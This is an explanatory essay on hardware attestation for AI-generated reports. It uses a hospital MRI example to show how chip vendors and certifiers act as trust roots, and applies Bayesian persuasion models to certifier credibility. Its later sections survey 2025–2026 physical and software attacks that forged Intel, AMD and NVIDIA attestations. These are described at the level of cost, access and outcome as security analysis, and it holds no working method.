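# Chip vendors, auditors and certifiers as trust roots: their incentives and the reliability of attested AI reports

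## What does an attestation prove, and who must be trusted?

In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about the software running on it, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running without relying on the machine owner's word. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to protect programs and data from the rest of the machine and its administrators. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all make hardware that supports attestation. It interests people who rely on AI because the text of an AI model's report doesn't show where it came from. A company could submit one model for testing but run a cheaper one, and the text would look much the same.

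A reader who relies on the signature must still trust the chip vendor, which controls the keys behind it, and the certifier, which decides which software is acceptable. A certifier is any party that declares that a piece of software, or the company running it, meets a standard. Vendors and certifiers are trust roots, meaning that the reader has to trust them without further proof because every other check depends on them. Both have customers, fees and rivals, so how far an attested report deserves belief depends partly on their economic incentives.

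### A report in a hospital

Suppose a hospital runs a model that reads MRI scans. A medical regulator tested and cleared version 3.2 of the software. A doctor opens a report stating that a scan shows no tumour, and wants to know whether version 3.2 produced the report. The hospital is the operator, which runs the pipeline and wants doctors to believe its reports. The pipeline consists of the model, the software around it, the settings and the hardware, any of which can change the result. The doctor is the receiver, who reads the report and decides whether to rely on it.

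The hospital may have drifted from the cleared version for ordinary reasons, such as an engineer installing an update early or swapping in a compressed copy of the model to save on hardware. Asking the hospital does not settle the matter. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* explains why with an example: someone who distrusts a colleague, and so asks him to run a program in a protected environment, gains nothing from the colleague's assurance that he did. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a set of slides from the certificate company DigiCert, describes almost the same hospital and lists what each party takes on faith, including the regulator's assumption that the hospital runs the approved version. Trzupek's remedy, which DigiCert sells, is to compare a fingerprint of the running model with a fingerprint of the cleared one.

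### From the factory to the verdict

The chain begins with a private key, which is used to make signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures but cannot make them. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private key into its Blackwell GPUs at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that AMD's server processors derive their signing key from fuses set in the factory.

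Attestation therefore depends on how the key gets into the chip at the factory. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the attestation architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes two methods. The manufacturer can generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, but must then keep it secret both where it is generated and on its way across the factory. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key itself, so that the private half never leaves the chip. The second method still carries a subtler risk, because an attacker who slips his own public key into the process gets a genuine vendor certificate for a key he controls.

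The doctor has no reason to trust a signature from an unknown key, so the vendor signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips. RFC 9334 calls this an endorsement. It covers only the hardware, specifically the chip's ability to measure software properly and keep its key secret.

As the machine starts, it measures the software it loads by computing a hash, a fixed-length number (384 bits on AMD's chips) that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one byte of the software produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second program with the same hash. Machines often measure in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system's kernel before running it, and the kernel can then measure the diagnostic software.

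A measurement can also leave things out. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that the launch measurement of a protected virtual machine covers only its initial state, so other mechanisms have to log the files it opens afterwards. The GPU's own evidence is narrower still. NVIDIA describes it as proof that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. If nothing in the chain hashes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the hospital could swap the model and every measurement would still match.

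The chip then combines the measurement with a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checking party has just sent, and signs the result. This signed package is the attestation. Without the nonce, the hospital could replay an attestation saved from the day of the regulator's inspection. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a nonce shows that the chip signed recently, but the measurement may date from the last time the machine started.

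In the last step, the checking party follows the certificates up to the vendor's root key, checks the signature and the nonce, and looks for the measurement in a list of approved ones, known as reference values or golden measurements. If the chip reported version 3.2's hash and the list contains it, the verdict is a pass. The verdict can reach the doctor in two ways. In the "passport" model of RFC 9334, the hospital collects a signed verdict in advance and presents it. In the "background-check" model, the doctor's computer receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a checking service that it trusts. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a commercial AI service that uses both models. For machines with AMD processors, software on the customer's side checks the evidence, with NVIDIA's help for the GPU. For machines with Intel processors, an Intel service issues a token that is valid for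 a few minutes.

An attestation verdict has no effect unless something depends on it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that logging attestations where nobody checks them does nothing for security. But strict enforcement can be dangerous in a hospital. Trzupek notes that a model which shuts down on a failed check can endanger a patient already in the scanner, and proposes enforcing the check at start-up and when releasing the key that decrypts the model, but never during a procedure.

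### From the loaded software to one report

So far the chain shows which software the hospital's machine loaded, but the doctor asked about one report. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, and a start-up check does not show where a particular report came from. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes ordinary attestation from proof of execution, in which the evidence also shows that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

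*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate of this kind for single AI answers. It contains the time; hashes of the query, the response and the model's weights; a device identifier; the software version; and the model's numerical precision. An auditor follows the certificate chain to the maker of the security chip, checks the signature, compares the system's state with a known-good policy, and compares the model's hash with the one its vendor published. Finally, the auditor links the page in the doctor's hand to the machine by hashing the response text and looking for the same hash in the certificate.

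Cohere gets a similar link through encryption. The protected environment generates a key pair, keeps the private key and puts the public key into the signed evidence. The customer encrypts a request with the public key, so only the attested environment can read it, and the environment encrypts the answer before sending it back. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also ties each answer to the result of a safety test run inside attested hardware.

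The largest AI services do not yet offer attested execution. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell the protected machines it runs on but do not expose it through their main AI interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. The paper still rates the technique as near-term, because companies could meet a legal mandate within two or three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

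### Who holds which role

RFC 9334 has a name for each part in the procedure.

| Role | In plain words | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine whose software is in question | The computer that runs the diagnostic model |
| Endorser | Whoever vouches for the chip and its key | The chip vendor |
| Reference value provider | Whoever supplies the list of approved measurements | The model's developer, or the regulator that cleared it |
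| Verifier | Whoever checks the evidence against the list and gives a verdict | A checking service, or software on the doctor's side |
| Relying party | Whoever acts on the verdict | The doctor |

One company can hold several of these roles. Trzupek treats the device maker and the AI vendor as endorsers and reference value providers, DigiCert as the verifier, and the regulator as a relying party. NVIDIA combines more of the roles. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* shows that the company hosts the golden measurements for its products, runs the service that compares evidence with them, and runs the service that reports whether the certificates behind those measurements are still valid. For a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, Intel describes its own service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers. They are independent of each other, but each checks hardware made by the company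 that runs it.

Handing the work to a single verifier is practical because a doctor's computer that accepts signed verdicts then needs a trust relationship only with the verifier, as Birkholz and colleagues note, and can ignore the endorsers and list-keepers behind it. But anyone who can alter the endorsements, the list or the rules of comparison can still turn a fail into a pass.

### What ran, and what deserves reliance

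The doctor needs two claims to be true. The chip vendor vouches that this software ran, and a certifier vouches that it is trustworthy.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) is right that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". According to Asad and colleagues, attestation on AMD's chips assumes that AMD has built no back door into the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, ships security firmware without exploitable flaws and distributes authentic certificates. The buyer swaps trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. Researchers have already extracted the root secret from first-generation chips, which is enough to forge attestations. The design also trusts whoever physically holds the machine not to tamper with the hardware, but treats whoever controls the host's software as an adversary, and in a hospital with its own server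 room these are the same people.

The chip provides no evidence for the claim about reliance. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and the chip will sign for software with a back door just as it will for a clean copy. Suppose the regulator tested version 3.2 almost entirely on images from new scanners, and the model misses many tumours on images from older ones. The hospital runs exactly version 3.2. The certificates are in order, the nonce is fresh, the hash is on the list, and the doctor gets a pass with a wrong report. The regulator made the mistake earlier, when it put that hash on the list. Let *f* be the false-pass rate, the probability that an unsound pipeline receives a pass. Longer keys and better chips do not change *f*.

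How much the doctor has to take on trust depends partly on whether the software is open. Anyone who can download the program, or rebuild an identical copy from public source code, can compute its hash and confirm that the list refers to that program. With closed software, as Imamura explains, the verifier learns only that something with this hash is running, and has to trust the supplier of the list for everything else. Cohere publishes the source of its protected environment for this reason.

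A public log of released software prevents an operator from deploying a malicious version and hiding it, but Trusted Computing Group concedes that the log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the code, and holds that a hash becomes meaningful only with something like an audit behind it. Even inspection is not enough for an AI model, because nobody can determine its diagnostic accuracy by reading its weights. Somebody has to run the model on scans with known answers and decide whether the results are good enough, and whoever makes that decision for others is a certifier.

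Approvals can also go out of date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to AI systems that assess grant applications, makes the strength of the evidence depend on how current the list is, as well as on the hardware and its vendor. If the regulator discovers the trouble with older scanners and withdraws its clearance, a hospital whose verifier still uses last month's list will keep getting passes. Even a current list depends on the judgement of those who wrote it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes it a core principle that auditors be independent third parties who manage conflicts of interest carefully, but no step in the attestation process checks for this independence.

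### Why commitment matters

An economic theory helps to explain why an operator would want attestation. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start from a 30 percent chance of guilt, so without further information the judge always acquits. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result honestly. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate one that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones then get that result. A judge who sees it puts the chance of guilt at one half, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed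 the investigation. She gains nothing from it, because she is right 70 times in 100, as she would be if she acquitted everyone. In the hospital's case, a guilty defendant corresponds to a sound pipeline, an innocent one to an unsound pipeline, and a conviction to relying on the report. With the same odds and stakes, an operator free to choose the test would choose one with *f* = 3/7.

The prosecutor gains only because he is committed, meaning bound in advance to a rule for what he will report in each case. If he could rewrite the result, he would always report "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow find such commitment in the law that requires American prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and in medical journals that consider only trials registered before the first patient enrols. Attestation is meant to provide commitment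 by machine. The test is a program with a known hash, and the operator cannot change the result afterwards. But this depends on the trust roots. A vendor able to sign for any software, or a certifier able to add any hash to the list, has the freedom to rig results that the operator gave up, so a report's value depends on how likely the receiver thinks it is that they have not used it. The operator also keeps some freedom. Imamura notes that a developer can run many attested audits and present only the favourable ones, and so advises receivers to specify the tests they require.

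Certifiers can weaken the claim about reliance without tampering with a key. Inflation means giving a better verdict than the certifier's own evidence supports, such as when a tester sees the missed tumours but passes version 3.2 anyway. Coarsening means merging different quality levels into one verdict, so the doctor sees the same "pass" for a model that barely met the standard and one that far exceeded it. Capture means that a certifier comes to serve the party it certifies, through bribes, fees, access or other dependence.

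## What is a certificate worth if its issuer may be dishonest?

A certificate is useful to the doctor only if it can change what she does, and if she distrusts the issuer enough she will ignore it. The odds from the prosecutor's example can be used to calculate how much distrust that takes. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of pipelines are sound, that sound ones always pass, and that unsound ones pass with probability *f*. The doctor relies on a report if, after seeing a pass, she thinks the pipeline is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. This threshold makes sense if relying on an unsound pipeline is as bad as ignoring a sound one.

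Out of 1,000 pipelines, all 300 sound ones pass, and so do 700 × *f* of the unsound ones. The chance that a pipeline with a pass is sound is therefore

P(sound | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*f*)

If *f* is 0.1, then 70 unsound pipelines pass and the chance is 300 in 370, or 81 percent. If *f* is 3/7 (about 0.43), then 300 unsound pipelines pass, as many as the sound ones, and the doctor is only just willing to rely on a pass. If *f* is any higher, she ignores passes.

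### When the interested party can override the test

This calculation assumes that the doctor sees the verdict the test actually produced, as the judge does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the sender first announces publicly how an institution will produce its report. With probability χ (the Greek letter chi), which they call the institution's credibility, the institution does as announced. Otherwise, the sender privately learns the truth and sends whatever message she likes. The receiver sees the message but doesn't know whether it came from the announced procedure or was chosen by the sender.

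In the hospital, an operator who gets the chance to choose the message will always choose a pass. An unsound pipeline can then pass because the test missed the fault, or because the operator overrode the test. The false-pass rate that the doctor faces is

effective *f* = χ*f* + (1 − χ)

Even a perfect test, with *f* = 0, leaves an effective rate of 1 − χ. The doctor tolerates at most 3/7, so χ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If χ is lower, no pass persuades her, however strict the announced test, because a stricter test improves only the verdicts that follow it. If χ is higher, the announced test can be somewhat lax, with *f* as high as 1 − 4/(7χ).

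| Credibility χ | Largest *f* the announced test can have | P(sound given a pass) if the test is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 0.63 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.56 | no test is strict enough | 49% |

The credibility χ that a certificate needs depends on the share *p* of pipelines that are sound and the probability *q* of soundness that the receiver requires before she relies on one. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) gives the minimum as (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, this is 4/7 again. But 50 percent is a low standard for reading scans, and a doctor who wants to be 90 percent sure needs χ of at least 0.95. The threshold also rises when fewer pipelines are sound. If only one in ten were, a doctor with the 50 percent standard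 would need 0.89.

### Two trust roots

A failure in either the chip chain (the vendor's keys, factory and certificates) or the certifier is enough to produce a false pass, so if the two fail independently, χ is the product of their credibilities.

If a chip chain holds with probability 0.9 and a certifier with probability 0.7, χ is 0.63. Even with a perfect test, 259 of the 700 unsound pipelines then pass, along with the 300 sound ones. True passes still outnumber false ones, so the doctor relies on them, but a test that itself let through 10 percent of unsound pipelines would be too lax for her to do so. If the chip chain's probability falls to 0.8, χ drops to 0.56, the 308 false passes outnumber the 300 true ones, and she ignores them all. The operators of the 300 sound pipelines lose as much as anyone, because their honest passes look the same as the bought ones.

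A certifier at 0.7 needs a chip chain of at least 0.82 beside it, and a certifier below 4/7 makes the pass worthless even on perfect hardware. Two equally good roots need 0.76 each. If a pass depended on four parties, any of whom could fake it alone, each would need 0.87. (Failures with a common cause, as when one company holds several roles, need a different calculation.)

A certifier's average credibility can also be misleading. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their model to institutions whose credibility depends on the truth they are reporting, and give the example of an autocrat who may find it easier to influence the media in a rich economy than in a poor one. In the hospital example, a sound pipeline passes whether or not anyone interferes, so only the certifier's credibility on unsound pipelines matters. Suppose a certifier is never under pressure about sound pipelines but gives in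 to pressure on half of the unsound ones. It acts honestly in 65 percent of all cases, which looks comfortably above the threshold. But at least half of unsound pipelines pass, so a pipeline that passes has at most a 46 percent chance of being sound.

### What the operator loses

The table assumes a fixed test. If the operator designs the test, as the prosecutor designed his investigation, he will offset a weak issuer by announcing a stricter one. He chooses *f* = 3/7 when χ = 1 and about 0.09 when χ = 0.63. In both cases the effective rate is 3/7 and the doctor relies on 600 reports in 1,000. The operator's gain stays at 600 as credibility falls from 1 to 4/7, and drops straight to zero below 4/7.

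Lipnowski and colleagues show that such sudden falls are common. If a fully informed receiver would refuse what the sender most wants in at least one state of the world, a fall occurs at some combination of starting odds and credibility. An unsound pipeline is such a state. But the fall rarely comes at full credibility. A sender with a very small chance of interfering does almost as well as one with none if the receiver will take the sender's favourite action without ruling out any state. A doctor who relies at 50 percent meets that condition, but if she insisted on certainty, the slightest doubt about the issuer would make every pass useless to her.

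An operator may already know that he controls the certifier when he announces the test. Lipnowski and colleagues find that the sender, here the operator, has the same best achievable payoff whether he learns of the chance to interfere before or after the announcement.

The operator's calculation leaves the doctor exactly indifferent and assumes that she then relies on the report. In a follow-up, *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) find that this assumption is typically harmless in models with finitely many states and actions. An operator with more credibility than it needs can make the test slightly stricter, so that the doctor prefers to rely on the report. They also construct an exception, in which a judge sees life imprisonment and the death penalty as equally just, but the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. If the judge chooses the death penalty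 when indifferent, the prosecutor does best to reveal nothing.

### Can distrust help the receiver?

When the doctor finds the issuer less credible, the operator has to announce a stricter test, but in the running example this does not help her. The effective false-pass rate stays at 3/7, so she is right 70 percent of the time, like the judge, and gains nothing from the reports. If a regulator instead fixes a perfect test, she does worse as credibility falls. She is right every time at χ = 1, 93 percent of the time at 0.9 and 74 percent at 0.63.

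But in an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, the receiver does gain. A head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. A large investment (2 units) earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one. A small investment (1 unit) earns 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 75 percent, nothing if it thinks the probability is below 25 percent, and 1 in between. With no report, it makes the small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

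If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best report is a vague one, which gives good news in three-quarters of good economies and one-quarter of bad ones. The firm makes a large investment after good news, when it believes the economy is good with a probability of exactly 75 percent, and a small one after bad news, when that probability is exactly 25 percent. The average investment is 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is still 1/4. At χ = 2/3 this report no longer produces a large investment, because the leader would send good news whenever she could interfere, and good news would raise the firm's belief only to 62.5 percent. She has to commission a fully truthful report instead. Even allowing for interference, good news then raises the belief to 75 percent again, while bad news reveals that the economy is bad, so the firm doesn't invest. The average investment falls to 4/3 and the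 firm's profit rises to 1/3. Below 2/3, not even a fully truthful report can produce a large investment, so the leader might as well say nothing, and the firm's profit returns to 1/4.

The firm gains because the bad news in the vague report left out information the firm could use. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that in almost all models where a fully credible sender would hide useful bad news this way, the receiver is better off with a less credible sender for some starting odds and some range of credibility. The result doesn't cover a doctor who can only rely on an AI report or ignore it, because she already knows for certain from a fail that the pipeline is unsound. If she had a middle course, such as using the AI report as a second opinion beside a radiologist's reading, she could be in the firm's position. Even then, the gain occurs only when credibility is just above the point of collapse,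 so it would be reckless to weaken an issuer deliberately to reach that range.

The leader in this example cares only about how much the firm invests. A hospital usually has a stake in the truth as well, since a missed tumour is bad for it too. *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) allows for a sender whose preferences depend on the truth. Commitment again binds with a fixed probability, and the sender never does worse when that probability rises. In a standard case where the truth can lie anywhere on a scale and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal action, some commitment can make both sides better off than none, and full commitment can make both better off still. So the bank example is not a general argument for distrust, because both sides can want a more credible issuer when their interests partly overlap.

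### A laboratory test

Fréchette and colleagues tested these ideas with 384 students at New York University, in 24 sessions of 25 rounds. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a reporting plan, which set the probability of each message for each colour. Then the sender saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The final message followed the announced plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the session, and everyone knew that probability. With these odds, the critical level of commitment is one half.

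Senders could lie about the ball's colour in half of the sessions, and in the other half they could say nothing but not lie. The table shows how much information their messages carried, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses of a receiver who updates perfectly. Zero means no useful information and 1 means full information.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
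|---|---|---|---|
| Lying possible: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lying possible: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Lying impossible: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lying impossible: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Where senders could lie, the predicted collapse occurred. Messages were worthless at 20 percent commitment, and raising commitment from 80 to 100 percent made little difference. The senders' secret revisions explain why. At 80 percent commitment, the announced plans scored 0.43 but the revised ones scored 0.02, because senders who saw a blue ball mostly switched to reporting red. Receivers seem to have expected this, since their guesses hardly responded to the announced plan at 20 percent commitment, whereas at full commitment they guessed red more often when the plan supported red more strongly.

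The senders were worse at using commitment than the theory assumes. At 80 percent commitment with lying possible, about 30 percent of the strategies amounted to reporting red whatever the ball's color, in both the announced plan and the revision. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, meaning that the sender can make a believable promise but acts as though he cannot. An operator might likewise pay for attestation and then announce a test so lax that nobody should believe a pass.

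The gap between the two sets of sessions is the more useful finding for attestation. At full commitment, the theory predicts that both groups of senders convey the same amount of information, but those who could not lie conveyed more than twice as much as those who could. At 20 percent commitment, the figures were 0.90 for senders who could not lie and 0.00 for those who could. When a sender can withhold but not forge, a sensible receiver treats silence as bad news, so senders with good news show it. A signature that nobody can forge puts the operator roughly in this position, but the operator can lie if a vendor key leaks or a certifier will list anything. Even with an unforgeable signature, the operator can still choose which genuine results to disclose. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs a case in which a sender runs several independent copies of a test, discloses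 the most favourable result, and does as well as under full commitment.

### Dishonesty as a fixed probability

The students knew the exact chance that a message followed the announced plan, but a doctor doesn't know whether χ for a chip chain is 0.9 or 0.8. In the running example, that difference determines whether she should rely on a pass. For a single decision, she can use her average estimate of χ, because the effective false-pass rate changes linearly with χ. But two careful doctors with slightly different estimates could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same certificate.

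These models also describe a single encounter, whereas certifiers issue many verdicts and some of their mistakes are discovered. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) describes work by Best and Quigley on a long-lived sender whose messages add to a public record of accuracy and so affect whether receivers believe it later.

The model takes χ as given, which is its largest omission. Real certifiers choose whether to inflate, and they weigh the fee against the risk of being caught. Their choice also depends on how much receivers rely on passes. Nobody has much reason to pay for a false pass while doctors ignore them, but once hospitals depend on passes, a false one is worth buying, and a certifier who deserved a χ of 0.7 before may no longer deserve it.

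## What power do chip vendors have over attestation?

How far a doctor can trust an attestation depends heavily on the company that made the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA issue the signing keys and can revoke them. They rate their firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, as current or out of date. They also define which attacks their chips have to withstand, run services that check the evidence, and keep much of the relevant code secret. Each of these decisions has both benefits and drawbacks for the vendor.

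| Decision | What the vendor gains | What it costs the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing device keys | Every check on its chips runs through its own root key | Secure factories and key storage, and lasting damage if a root key leaks |
| Rating firmware | A generous rating keeps customers' machines passing | A strict rating annoys customers, and a generous one loses its meaning |
| Revoking keys | A leaked key stops producing passes | Machines that customers have paid for start to fail |
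| Declaring which attacks count | A narrow definition saves a redesign | Criticism, and perhaps buyers who need more |
| Running the checking service | Control over the verdict and a closer tie to customers | Running costs, and the blame for a wrong verdict |
| Keeping firmware closed | Rivals cannot copy the design | Outsiders find flaws late |

The doctor doesn't pay for any of this. NVIDIA's customers are mostly cloud companies and operators, since data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

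This matters less in ordinary confidential computing, where the customer is also the receiver of the attestation. A bank that rents a protected machine checks the attestation itself because its own data is at stake, and it would stop paying extra if it thought the check was worthless. With an attested AI report, the hospital buys or rents the machine, but the doctor is the receiver and wants to check the hospital.

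### Keys, ratings and secret code

AMD keeps its root key in tamper-resistant devices and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family, as Asad and colleagues describe. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip. A chip's signing key changes with its firmware version, so that someone who steals a key from old firmware can't pose as an updated machine. Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) that a verifier uses the chip's identifier and firmware version to look up the matching certificate on an AMD server.

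AMD can therefore certify a new key for a chip that left the factory years ago, which suggests that it kept the chip's secret or something equivalent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) states that the vendor knows either the signing key or the secret behind it. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area of a machine that attestation describes.) *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer who builds on this hardware, says that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep this material, but calls the idea speculative.

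Whether the vendor kept the device secrets makes only a limited difference to the doctor. A vendor that had destroyed them all could still create a new key, certify it with the root key and sign any attestation it liked. Keeping the secrets would only make the forgery harder to notice, because it would seem to come from a known chip.

Chip vendors also have the less visible power to rate firmware. Intel's checking software returns a status with its verdict. The best status, UpToDate, means the machine has the latest security updates, though attackers may still be able to break it. In 2022, researchers found that Intel platforms with publicly known flaws kept a trusted status for months after disclosure. Vendors have a commercial reason to wait, because downgrading a platform immediately causes machines to fail checks at customers who did nothing wrong, and revoking keys is even more drastic.

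A checking service can also check less than its name suggests. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post by an engineer then working on confidential computing at Google, compares several of these services. At the time, Intel's service confirmed that the evidence came from a genuine Intel machine with a certain security status, but did not check the other measurements in it. Microsoft's service returned those measurements for the customer to compare. A hospital could therefore truthfully tell its doctors that Intel had verified its machine, even if Intel had not checked the diagnostic software.

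Shen and Qin report that AMD publishes nothing about how its chips protect the secret behind their keys, so they had to work out the protection themselves. They extracted the root secret from AMD's first-generation chips, called Milan, and could then forge attestations for any firmware version. They started from a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 in a short bulletin without technical details. For about five years, outsiders could not tell whether that flaw was dangerous in practice.

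Cloud companies add closed firmware of their own. The engineer at Google says each company has spent billions of dollars learning to build its infrastructure and won't publish it for competitors to copy. Microsoft once ran a private trial that let customers supply their own firmware, but too few wanted to maintain it. The engineer estimates that offering this choice properly would cost at least $20 million, plus at least $1 million a year, and sees too little customer demand to justify it.

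### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Intel's SGX protects single programs, and its TDX protects whole virtual machines, as does AMD's SEV-SNP. In autumn 2025 researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on these products. All three need physical access to the machine.

The WireTap team obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They used it to forge SGX attestations that Intel's own verification library accepted. With one of these, they joined a blockchain's test network and received a secret meant only for genuine protected machines. The Battering RAM attack also affected SGX, and AMD acknowledges in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the attack could compromise both the secrecy and the integrity of virtual machines under SEV-SNP.

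Those two attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the WireTap work to current servers, again for under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with UpToDate status and could then sign any SGX or TDX attestation with no protection running. One forged attestation received Intel's highest rating even though its measurements were nonsensical.

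The team also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so a chatbot appeared to run on protected hardware when it did not. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that this worked because NVIDIA's protection depends on the processor's. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This was a serious breach, but they did not forge an AMD attestation.

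ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes BadRAM, an earlier physical attack in which other researchers forged AMD attestations with equipment costing less than $10. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash function when checking signatures on microcode, the instructions that control the processor's inner workings. This let an attacker load malicious microcode, even on a machine with SEV-SNP. AMD issued a fix.

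In 2026 researchers found several ways to defeat AMD's protection without physical access to the machine. With one attack, Fabricked, a malicious cloud host could forge attestations (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*). *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another way to forge them, which succeeded in every attempt on two recent generations of processors. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that gained full access to the memory of a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

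| Attack | Access it needs | What the researchers showed | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Forged Intel SGX attestations | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Broke into protected Intel and AMD environments | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Forged Intel SGX and TDX attestations and misused an NVIDIA one | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's firmware | Forged AMD attestations | AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted |
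| BreakFAST (2026) | Control of the host's software | Forged AMD attestations | In scope |
| Staleus (2026) | Control of the host's software | Read and altered an attested AMD virtual machine | In scope |

The last column depends on the threat model, a vendor's published list of the attackers its product is meant to resist. AMD treats the software on the host machine as hostile, so it accepted BreakFAST and Staleus and issued advisories. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks fall outside the model. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The notice announces no revocation and no change to those processors' rating. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel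 also indicated that no microcode update can repair the memory encryption in its current processors.

That weakness came from a trade-off that suited buyers. Intel's earlier processors for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version uses weaker encryption so that it can protect a terabyte, the sort of capacity data centre operators want.

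### Is it honest to exclude physical attacks?

AMD can fairly reply that it never promised to stop physical attacks. Its technical paper on SEV-SNP lists the attacks that SEV-SNP doesn't cover, and its bulletins point back to that list. The exclusion also makes engineering sense. In a comment on Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Rob Stubbs argues that a processor can hardly defend a whole machine against physical attack, because that would take the anti-tamper mechanisms of specialised security devices. Large cloud companies also guard their buildings. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, so a stranger carrying attack equipment won't get near a server.

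Schneier, a security writer, disagrees with the vendors and holds that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) partly supports him. Its reporter counted more than a dozen organisations, besides those already discussed, whose assurances about protection against physical access were confusing, misleading or false. Service providers' promises to users had left out the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks. Meta, a partial exception, said that WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from AMD's hardware.

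The exclusion of physical attacks is honest toward buyers, since a cloud company can read the threat model and secure its own buildings. The doctor receives only a verdict, which includes no information about the threat model or the server's physical security. A server behind Google's guards and one on the hospital's workbench both come back as valid, though they offer very different levels of assurance. If the hospital owns the server, the exclusion covers attacks by the party she is trying to check.

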